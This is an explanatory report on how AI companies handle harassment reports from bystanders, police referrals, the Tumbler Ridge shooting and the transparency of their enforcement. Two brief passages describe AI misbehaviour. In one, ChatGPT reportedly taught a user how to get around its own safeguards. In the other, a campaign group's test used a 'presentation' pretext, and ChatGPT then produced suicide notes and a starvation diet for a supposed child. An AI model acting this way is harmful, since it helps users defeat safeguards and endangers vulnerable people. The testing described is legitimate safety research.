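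She gets stuck much earlier on Mistral's form. According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, she must first choose a category, and "harmful speech" seems closest. She must then enter the full URL of the content, such as a link to a Le Chat conversation. In the form itself, *Report Content*, Mistral tells anyone reporting a private chat to share it first, but only her former partner can do that. She could upload the PDF somewhere and enter that address, but this would put a damaging document online without leading Mistral to the chat.

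She could have filled in the remaining fields in a few minutes. Mistral asks what happens in the content, who is involved, when or how it appeared, and why she thinks it breaks the law or Mistral's rules. It also asks for her name, email address and country, and promises not to share her contact details with third parties.

Google's likeness complaint accepts files, but the main upload must be an image or video, not a PDF. Before uploading, she has to sign in or open an account, complete the selfie check, and enter her legal name and country. Google does allow PDFs in the optional field for screenshots that give context, but she can't submit a screenshot on its own. If she converts a page of the report into an image, the automated system will probably classify the picture as not made by Google's AI, even if Gemini wrote every word in it, and she won't be able to continue. The selfie wouldn't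 help either, because the document has no face to compare it with. Google sends people who want illegal content removed to a general reporting tool, but removing a web page would not delete a file from her employer's inbox.

An email to Anthropic would at least let her attach the PDF. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives usersafety@anthropic.com as the address for reporting outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful. It also prohibits harassment and using Claude to score people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. An honesty score of 22 fits that description closely. She could quote the rule, name the sender and ask for action against his account, so that Anthropic doesn't reject the report for lacking a prompt to replicate. But if he used ChatGPT, Anthropic will find nothing, and she may never learn that she wrote to the wrong company.

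### Removing personal data and false statements from answers

Companies deal separately with chatbots that give anyone who asks false or unwanted information about a person, which was Kevin Roose's problem. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that some privacy laws let people ask the company to stop inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or outdated information about them from appearing in answers. They can make the request through OpenAI's privacy portal without an account. OpenAI's privacy policy for countries outside the US and Europe, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also lets people use the portal to ask OpenAI to correct or remove false statements about them.

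OpenAI asks for links to the chats in question. Meta has its own form for reporting personal information in an AI response, where people add the relevant prompts and screenshots, according to All About Cookies' *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training*. A bystander can usually get this evidence by typing her own name into the chatbot and saving the answer. She may have to try several times, because chatbots don't give everyone the same answer.

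OpenAI weighs privacy against public interests such as access to information, and it warns that submitting its personal data removal form doesn't guarantee removal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting*, the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024 and completed almost 99% of them (75,560) at least in part. That total may include many users correcting their own account details, and OpenAI doesn't give a separate success rate for people who dispute ChatGPT's output about them.

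Sometimes a chatbot repeats a false claim from a website. Meta has a separate form for reporting a source that its assistant has used. OpenAI says in its reporting guide that staff may review reported websites and apply filters so that ChatGPT relies on them less. Anthropic will block a web address from Claude's answers, but only for someone who can prove that they own it, so a person defamed on someone else's blog cannot use this route.

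None of these requests would help the woman with the PDF much. Her former partner probably typed in her name and his accusations himself, and ChatGPT turned them into a report. If she asked ChatGPT about herself, it might give no information about her, so she would have no false answer to send to OpenAI.

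## What does a company do with a report, and when does it call the police?

Suppose the woman with the PDF reports it to OpenAI, and her former partner did write it with ChatGPT. Someone at the company has to find his account, decide whether he broke the rules and judge whether he might hurt her. OpenAI has described in some detail how it does this when its own software flags a user, but it has said far less about how it handles reports from other people.

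### From the inbox to a decision

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), the company scans ChatGPT conversations automatically. Its tools include classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as threats, and software that compares uploads with known harmful files. When these tools flag something, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find that the user broke a rule, or pass it on for a more detailed review.

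OpenAI doesn't mention outside reports in that post, but it covers them in four sentences of *Transparency & content moderation*, updated on 4 May 2026. The company aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and will tell the sender whether it took action, "as appropriate". This is slightly more than it offers on the reporting form, but OpenAI can still choose not to reply.

An automated flag is tied to an account, so reviewers know whose chats to read. The woman can supply only her former partner's name and email address. OpenAI doesn't explain how hard its staff look if these match no account, or whether they may search all chats for the victim's name. That search might find him quickly, but it would also mean going through other people's private conversations at a stranger's request.

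OpenAI then triages the reports, but it doesn't publish its order of priority. The queue may be long. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. It makes sense, then, for a bystander who has received a threat to mention it in the first line of the report.

Having a person review the context matters a great deal in a case like hers. Judging by the PDF alone, the man might have asked for an honest opinion of a relationship, but his chats could reveal that he asked for something to get her fired. OpenAI uses automated systems and a trained team to review reports about shared chats and customised chatbots, but it doesn't say whether the team also reads the user's private conversations.

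If the reviewer finds a violation, OpenAI can warn the user, suspend him temporarily or close his account. It lists harassment as a possible reason for a warning or closure, but not for a suspension. Anthropic can warn a user, slow his access or cut it off on suspicion alone. A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI emails him a link to do so, but its moderation page doesn't offer an appeal to someone whose report it has rejected.

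Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. About 11% of appeals succeeded, so mistaken bans are common enough to justify an appeals process. These figures are a poor measure of harassment, because Anthropic also bans people for reasons such as opening an account from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many bans began with a report from outside the company.

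OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Anthropic has begun collecting face data from some flagged users to check their identity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. That could make it harder for a banned stalker to return, but it also gives the company very sensitive information about people who may have done nothing wrong.

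The table compares what OpenAI has published about the two kinds of case.

| Step | Flag from OpenAI's own software | Report from a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the account | Comes with the flag | No public explanation |
| Triage | Reviewers dismiss, deprioritise or escalate | No public explanation |
| Human review | Conversation, context and past behaviour | A trained team, with few details |
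| Account action | Warning, suspension or closure | The same penalties |
| Notice of the result | OpenAI may give the user its reasons | "As appropriate" |
| Appeal | Yes, for the user | None mentioned for the reporter |
| New accounts | OpenAI tries to detect them | No separate explanation |
| Police referral | Detailed investigation of serious cases | No separate explanation |

OpenAI may handle both kinds of case the same way once it has found the account, but it hasn't said so. In Doe v. OpenAI, the victim heard only from the support desk.

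The last step applies to very few cases. When a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and scores the risk against set criteria. It notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most other enforcement involves only the company and the user, so the person the user is writing about would not hear of it.

### Tumbler Ridge

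In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described several scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees thought she intended to commit real violence. Several urged senior managers to alert the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*.

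OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. According to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company's threshold for contacting them was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, in *RCMP confirm police were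 contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

After Van Rootselaar's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back had missed her, but didn't say when she had opened the account. Staff apparently found it because they had a name to look for, which a relative or neighbour who reports someone can also supply.

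O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and police experts. Under the new criteria, a case can qualify even if the user never discusses the target, method and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. She promised further work on the criteria, a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and more local sources of help for people in distress.

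OpenAI would not tell reporters when it had changed the criteria, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the change came well before February, OpenAI had time to re-examine accounts it had recently banned for violence, but O'Leary didn't say whether it did.

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby believes the attack could have been prevented. He may be right, but that depends on what the police would have done with a tip eight months earlier.

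### What has changed since

OpenAI made "over 200" referrals to the police between July and September 2026, according to its post of 30 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Referrals are still very rare, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. We can't tell from the total how many referrals were justified or how many began with a bystander's report. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026).

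At least one referral led police to check on the person at risk. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. He soon wrote about raping and murdering his former girlfriend, and said he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave two months of his chats to the local sheriff's office, and officers went to check that she was safe, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story.

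The woman had saved screenshots of the threats and sexual messages he kept sending from app-generated phone numbers. The police arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies in exchange for eight years' probation. Only the police had both OpenAI's record of the chats, which contained a plan she might never have known about, and her screenshots, which were evidence that he was still pursuing her.

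Anthropic has also gone to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases about six weeks apart. In August, a Claude user in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the police four days after the messages. The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him. In the other case, a Florida woman told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. Automated monitoring flagged her messages, staff read them, and deputies arrested her. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

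Both threats were serious enough to report, but neither target was an ordinary private person, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic would act as readily for a woman threatened by a former partner. Brinsa objects that Anthropic hasn't published its threshold for referrals, who applies it or how quickly they have to act, though he doesn't object to either referral.

Anthropic's privacy policy gives it wide discretion. Under the version in effect since 8 July 2026, the company can share conversations with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, among other grounds, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical essay. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already allowed disclosure to protect the health and safety of "you or any other person".

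When O'Leary wrote her letter, Canadian privacy law didn't require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced on 10 June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). An AI safety advocate quoted there warned that the bill's effectiveness depends on the details. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

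British Columbia then sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Attorney General Sharma said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Days later, a journalist published some of the conversations, and the federal government said they raised "serious questions" about OpenAI. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. Sharma asked for changes to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

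### When the police ask the company

A bystander can also start with the police. Officers can demand records that the company wouldn't give her, and they don't have to persuade an abuse team that the case is serious. Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of request in a report on the second half of 2025.

In a *preservation request*, the police ask a company to keep an account's data while they get legal authority to see it. In the United States this lasts 90 days. The company hands over nothing yet, but the request protects evidence a suspect might otherwise delete. A *non-content request*, often a subpoena, covers details such as the account holder's name and email address. A *content request* covers prompts and answers, and for this the police need something stronger, such as a search warrant. In an *emergency request*, the police ask the company to disclose data voluntarily because someone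 may be killed or seriously injured.

| Request | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Not listed | Not listed | 7 received |
| Non-content | 224 received, data disclosed in 146 | 620 received | 20 received, data disclosed in 7 |
| Content | 75 received, data disclosed in 62 | 146 received | 2 received, data disclosed in 2 |
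| Emergency | 10 received, data disclosed in 1 | 28 received | 0 received |

OpenAI's 2025 figures come from its report on government requests, and its 2026 figures from *Trust & transparency*. Both sets cover every kind of investigation, so most of the requests may have nothing to do with stalking. All three kinds of request to OpenAI roughly doubled or tripled between the two periods, which suggests that investigators are learning to ask for chat logs.

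OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. It may have found no matching account for the others, or judged that they didn't meet the legal test. So telling the police about an emergency may not get them the chats immediately. A victim can help by giving an officer every email address and phone number the man has used, and by asking the officer to send OpenAI a preservation request that day. OpenAI takes legal demands from government agencies through an online portal called Kodex, which a local officer may never have used.

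If the police ask Anthropic for a stalker's data, he could learn that his victim has reported him. Anthropic tells users when a government asks for their data unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency involving imminent serious harm. The victim can ask the officer whether a court can order the company to keep the request secret.

### How sure should a company be before it calls?

Some people want companies to report users to the police more readily, and they cite attacks that companies could have reported beforehand but didn't. Before anyone died, some OpenAI employees thought the company should report Van Rootselaar. Doe's law firm, Edelson PC, asks in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* whether OpenAI's policies took account of the risk of not reporting or "only the risk of over-reporting". Eby wants every company in Canada to have the same minimum threshold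 for reporting, because he doesn't trust them to set their own.

Privacy is the usual argument for a high threshold. In September 2025 OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). O'Leary likewise defended the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. The critic of Anthropic's new policy objects to a company handing over conversations based on its own good-faith belief. Department of Justice Canada's analysis, *Bill C-34* (2026), also lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill affects.

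A mistaken referral can also send armed officers to the home of someone who was joking or writing fiction. And if people learn that typing violent thoughts into a chatbot may bring the police, some will stop, including people who are frightened by their thoughts and might have accepted a suggestion to get help.

Even careful reviewers will make many mistakes, because real danger is rare. An invented example makes the problem clearer. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports and 1% of them, or 100, involve real danger. Its reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous cases and wrongly escalate 5% of the other 9,900:

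- correct escalations: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false escalations: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- share of escalations that are correct: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The reviewers judge 95% of the harmless cases correctly, but about 85% of the people they escalate are not dangerous. They also miss ten dangerous people. The next table changes one thing at a time, and its numbers are all invented too.

| Change to the example | Correct escalations | False escalations | Share correct | Dangerous cases missed |
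|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 of 100 |
| Reviewers wrongly escalate 1% instead of 5% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 of 100 |
| 10% of reports involve real danger | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 of 1,000 |
| A second team reviews every escalation, with the same error rates | 81 | About 25 | 77% | 19 of 100 |

A second review removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of dangerous people missed. The calculation assumes that the two teams make unrelated mistakes, but they would read the same chats and probably misread some in the same way, so the second review would remove fewer false alarms than calculated.

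Bystanders often know about threats and visits that never appear in a chat log, so their reports may involve real danger more often than automated flags do. If so, a larger share of the police referrals based on those reports will be correct. No company has published the figures needed to check this.

Staff can also act without calling the police. They could phone the woman and ask what has happened since she wrote, or suspend the account while they investigate. They could also warn her directly, and a later section covers whether the law might require them to. A mistaken phone call does far less damage than a mistaken police visit, so a company can reasonably phone her on weaker evidence.

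### False and malicious reports

Some people will report others in bad faith. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes a small group of accounts that used its models to write complaints about posts by independent Vietnamese media on Facebook and YouTube. The complaints were generic, and OpenAI found no sign that they led to any posts being removed. A personal enemy could write a far more convincing complaint, with names, dates and a forged chat transcript.

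Suppose a man who is stalking his former partner reports her before she reports him. He knows her full name, email addresses and phone number, so his report may be more complete than most honest ones. He claims that she is threatening him and attaches a real message from her that says, "Come here again and you'll regret it." A reviewer opens her account and finds that she has been asking ChatGPT how to buy a gun and what counts as self-defence. She asked because she is frightened of him, but a hurried reviewer could read the chats as preparation for an attack.

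She might then lose her account and any notes she kept there about his behaviour, or the police might visit her. If OpenAI told him it had acted on his report, he would also learn that she uses ChatGPT and that he can get OpenAI to act against her by reporting her.

A company can reduce this risk by treating a report as a reason to look at an account, never as proof. Reviewers should read enough of the chats to see who is afraid of whom, and check whether the person accused has already reported the accuser. They should be careful about what they tell the person reporting, although too much secrecy leaves genuine victims with no answer.

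Companies can also penalise dishonest reporters. OpenAI may act against people who submit "manifestly unfounded" notices, and it can cut off support for malicious conduct, though it welcomes reports made in good faith. Staff need to apply these rules cautiously. Honest bystanders often have to guess which company's chatbot someone used, so a company that finds no matching account shouldn't assume the reporter lied.

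## Do developers act on the reports they receive?

OpenAI's support desk acknowledged Doe's notice within a day, but she never learned whether anyone acted on it. An acknowledgement confirms only that a report has arrived. It is one of four outcomes to look for, along with a reply explaining what the company decided and why, action on the account, and a fix to the model. Each needs separate evidence.

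Social networks can assess a report quickly and still leave the content up. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess notices of illegal hate speech, but nearly 80% of the content stayed up. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess notices from ordinary users. When expert organisations used their own specialised channels, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content. There is less evidence on AI developers, and most of it concerns replies or published statistics.

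### Replies

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily comply, they sometimes added that the request was for a presentation. It wrote fictional suicide notes and a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day. On 17 September the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one, then monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks.

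OpenAI sent one reply, on 24 September. It was an acknowledgement at best, not a reasoned reply, because it didn't identify the report it was answering, promise any change to the chatbot or explain how to take the matter further. OpenAI now promises on its form to send a message confirming receipt. If it was already sending those messages in 2025, either 19 of them failed to arrive or the researchers didn't count them.

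One reply to 20 reports is a rate of 5%, but such a small sample is consistent with a wide range of true reply rates. The usual exact method sets the limits of a 95% interval so that the chance of getting one or more replies to 20 reports is 2.5% at the lower limit, and the chance of getting one or none is 2.5% at the upper limit.

- lower limit: 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.1%
- upper limit: (1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 25%

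On these figures, OpenAI could have been answering one report in 800 or one in four.

Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes OpenAI handled each report independently. All 20 came from one account on one day and concerned the same two conversations. A reviewer may have opened them together and answered once, which would explain why the reply didn't identify a particular report. In that case, the sample would be one batch that got one reply, and the interval would run from 2.5% to 100%. Alternatively, a spam filter could have discarded 19 of the reports because they were nearly identical.

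The researchers titled part of their account "OpenAI fails to act", but they examined only emails. OpenAI may have used the reports to adjust its safeguards without telling the girl. Repeating the same prompts a few weeks later would have given some evidence of whether it had.

The result is also hard to apply to bystanders. The girl was reporting answers to her own prompts, so OpenAI had the conversations and there was no harasser to ban. A bystander's report takes more work, but it may get more attention if another person is in danger. The test is more than a year old. When the group published it, the European Commission was still deciding whether to put ChatGPT under stricter rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). The Commission has since applied them, and OpenAI may have changed how it answers reports.

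### Account action

Developers do ban people, but it is unclear how often a report from outside leads to a ban. Anthropic (2026) publishes totals every six months, and the latest differ sharply from the previous set, released in January.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
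| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold, while appeals stayed at about 3.5% of bans. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, so Anthropic either made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them. Anthropic doesn't separately report bans that began with a victim's report, and 10,000 such bans would be less than 0.1% of the latest total.

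Anthropic could probably provide a breakdown, since it already divides most of its reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material by how it found the material. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 reports came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires companies to publish more. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the company's figures for that year. OpenAI counts notices from outside the company separately from violations it found itself, and it gives median times in hours. It says it acted on some of the notices and closed others because it found no violation.

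These figures still don't show how OpenAI handles reports from bystanders, because it groups the notices by the kind of violation alleged, not by whether the reporter was a user. It also counts warnings as suspensions in its figures for violations it found itself, so readers can't tell how many users lost access.

The median times can mislead too. OpenAI calculates the time for a broad category as the median of its subcategories' medians, however many reports each one contains. Suppose a category has three subcategories:

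| Subcategory (invented) | Notices | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 hour |
| B | 10 | 2 hours |
| C | 1,000 | 300 hours |

OpenAI would report a median of 2 hours for the category, although about half of all the notices took 300 hours or longer.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those features of Claude's website and app that fall under the law. In the overview, Anthropic says it finds violations there through its own detection systems and reports from users. Its description of the data it has reported mentions its own detection and the web addresses that its search provider blocked, but not the user reports.

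According to OpenAI's account of its 2024 moderation, it first checked reported content against its own rules and considered the law only if the content broke none of them. A bystander who struggles to explain why a document is illegal may therefore succeed by pointing to a rule against harassment. But most of the penalties OpenAI listed applied to things people had shared or published. It could disable a link to a conversation, remove a customised chatbot from its store or block a search result. For a private chat that produced a harassing letter, the main penalty on the list was closing the account, which OpenAI described as a response to "egregious violations", such as uploading child abuse material or repeatedly uploading other prohibited content. By that standard, a first report about one letter might well lead to no more than a warning.

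Other companies publish clearer figures. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, discloses how many notices of illegal content it received, how many led to action, whether it acted under its own guidelines or the law, and a median time. An AI developer could publish the same figures for abuse notices, with a separate count for notices from people who don't use its product.

Doe's experience resembles the pattern on social networks, where expert organisations got results that ordinary users did not. OpenAI suspended the man's accounts soon after hearing from Doe's lawyers, though the lawyers also had a stronger case than she'd had in November.

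### What companies disclose

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about what they tell the public. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The average company earned about 41 points out of 100. Three of the questions bear on reports of harm:

- Does the company disclose a way for users to give feedback, and does it summarise the main kinds it receives?
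- Does it disclose incidents in which people misused the model?
- Does it publish statistics on how it enforces its acceptable use policy?

The first two questions belong to a group of seven about monitoring a model after release, and the third belongs to a group of five about acceptable use. The table gives the group scores for IBM, which had the highest overall score, and for the companies whose reporting forms appeared earlier.

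| Company | Monitoring after release (out of 7) | Acceptable use (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 5 |
| Google | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | 3 |

The group scores limit how many companies could have met each standard. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the image generator Midjourney also scored zero on monitoring, so at most nine of the 13 companies met the standard for feedback or the one for misuse incidents. IBM certainly met both. Anthropic, the only company with full marks on acceptable use, certainly published enforcement statistics. Meta can't have done so for its model, since its two points were for describing permitted users and uses, which all 13 companies did. So between one and 12 companies met the standard for enforcement statistics.

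A company that scored zero on monitoring may still have a reporting system. None of the four companies with that score had submitted its own report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves with the help of an AI agent and may have missed something. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft was among those that declined. The scores are also getting old, and xAI now has a public form for reporting intimate images.

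Wan and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, not how well they performed. A company could earn the point for feedback by summarising complaints from paying customers while ignoring every bystander who wrote to it. A company that answered bystanders promptly but published nothing about it would earn no point.

### Public explanations and model fixes

Companies sometimes respond publicly when a harm reaches the news. *From Incidents to Insights* looked for such responses in the AI Incident Database, using all 962 incidents recorded by 10 March 2025 and the 4,743 news stories and other documents attached to them. The database's editors had labelled 163 of these documents, from 48 incidents (5%), as responses. The researchers read everything attached to those 48 incidents to see who had responded and what they had offered.

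The database defines a response as an official public statement from a company or person allegedly responsible for the system, but 97% of the documents labelled as responses didn't meet that definition. Many contained reactions from victims, campaigners or politicians. In others, a company had only answered a journalist's questions, often by blaming someone else. For example, the publisher of Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, and it said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

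Only five documents were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. (The paper once gives the total number of responses as 64 instead of 163, but 163 fits the 97%.) Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. The company behind a security robot that hit a toddler in a shopping centre issued an incident report. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot was producing inaccurate historical images and said it was working on a fix. The researchers found that in these statements the companies said they intended to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently.

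The public often reacted most strongly when there was no known company to hold responsible. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of their classmates. The database has 21 documents labelled as responses to that incident, and they describe what parents, the school, the police and legislators did. Nobody had identified the program used to make the images, so no developer had to explain itself.

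The researchers also found tentative signs that companies respond more seriously when the victim is an organisation. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month of one such incident, but offered only a blog post about its chatbot Tay. The two events were very different and several years apart, so the comparison is weak evidence of a general pattern.

The study probably understates how often companies act. It could include only public statements, so a private reply to a victim or a quiet ban wouldn't appear. The database relies on news coverage, which most bystanders' cases never get. It may also omit model fixes that companies don't announce and journalists don't notice. The restrictions on Grok's image editing in January 2026 were a visible fix, but they followed an international scandal, so they show little about what one person's report can achieve.

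### An audit of reports from non-users

A better test would check whether a bystander's report leads the developer to act on the harasser's account. Independent auditors could do this by filing the report themselves and controlling the account they report.

For each company, the auditors would recruit 200 pairs of consenting adults. One person in each pair would open an account and have the chatbot write a humiliating "assessment" of the other, who has never used the product. The second person would receive it by email and report it through the public form, using only what a real victim would have. The auditors could then check the first person's account to see whether the company had warned or banned its owner, even if the company never replied to the report.

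| Outcome | What the auditors would record |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Whether a confirmation arrives, when, and whether it includes a case number |
| Reasoned reply | Whether the company gives a decision and a reason within 30 days |
| Account action | Any warning, restriction or ban, and when it takes effect |
| Model fix | How often new accounts can obtain a similar document before the reports and 90 days after them |

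Developers update their models constantly, so for the last measurement the auditors should also test similar requests that nobody has reported. If the chatbot becomes equally strict about both kinds of request, the reports probably didn't cause the change.

In half the pairs, chosen at random, the victim would give the email address linked to the user's account. In the other half, she would give his name and a different address. If the company acts far more often in the first half, its main difficulty is finding accounts. If it rarely acts in either, the problem is probably how it sorts or judges reports. With 100 pairs in each half, the audit would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the company acted in 50% of cases in one half and 30% in the other.

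Suppose the company banned 10 of the 200 users. That is 5%, the same rate as in the test of OpenAI's form, but the 95% interval would be only about 2% to 9%. This depends on using 200 separate pairs, with different wording, over several months. If ten people filed 20 reports each, and the results of each person's reports had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 reports would be worth only about 19 independent ones:

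200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 19

The auditors should also include perhaps 100 false accusations, in which the accuser submits a forged document and the accused person has used the chatbot only for harmless tasks. The company should leave the accused person's account alone. Without this check, a company could get a perfect score by banning everyone who is reported, a policy that stalkers could use against their victims.

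None of the invented cases should include threats of violence, because a convincing one could send the police to a participant's home. The test reports would also take up time that reviewers could spend on real victims, though 300 over six months would average fewer than two a day. OpenAI asks people to declare that their reports are truthful, so the auditors would need legal authority or permission from senior managers. The staff who review reports shouldn't know which ones are tests.

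To learn how companies handle emergencies, the auditors would have to examine real notices. They could read 300 randomly chosen notices from non-users, plus every notice that mentions violence, along with the company's internal records. They would check who read each notice and how soon, whether staff found the account, and whether the decision was reasonable. This would also show how many bystanders' reports involve real danger, which is not yet known and matters for deciding when to call the police.

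EU law already provides some of what such an audit would need. Its stricter rules for ChatGPT require OpenAI to assess the risks of its service every year, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Services under those rules must also be independently audited every year, and auditors already check whether people who report content hear back in time. KPMG found that 43% of the audit reports for 2024/2025 gave a negative opinion on that point. But an audit limited to the features that the law covers could examine how OpenAI handles shared links without examining the private chat that produced a PDF used to harass someone.

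## What can a victim demand when the harm is a published image or post?

A victim is in a stronger position when the harmful material is public, such as a fake nude on a social network. She can send the company hosting it a link, and EU law entitles her to a decision. US law gives her a similar right, but only for intimate images.

### What chatbots have borrowed from social networks

Social networks handled complaints from strangers long before chatbots existed. Someone reports a post, a moderator looks at it, and the company removes it or leaves it up. In principle this works for people without an account, because the post is the evidence. But the easiest report button is usually inside the app, so a non-user may have to find a separate web form and ask a friend for a link to the post.

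AI companies have copied the link field, the list of categories and the confirmation email. These work much better for shared conversations, public characters and video feeds than for private chats.

### Notice and action in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), "any individual or entity" can report illegal content to a hosting service, meaning one that stores material for its users. The person reporting doesn't have to be a customer. Article 16 of the law sets out what a notice should contain:

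- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, usually a web address, plus any other details needed to find it
- the sender's name and email address, except when reporting child sexual abuse
- a statement that the sender honestly believes the notice is accurate and complete

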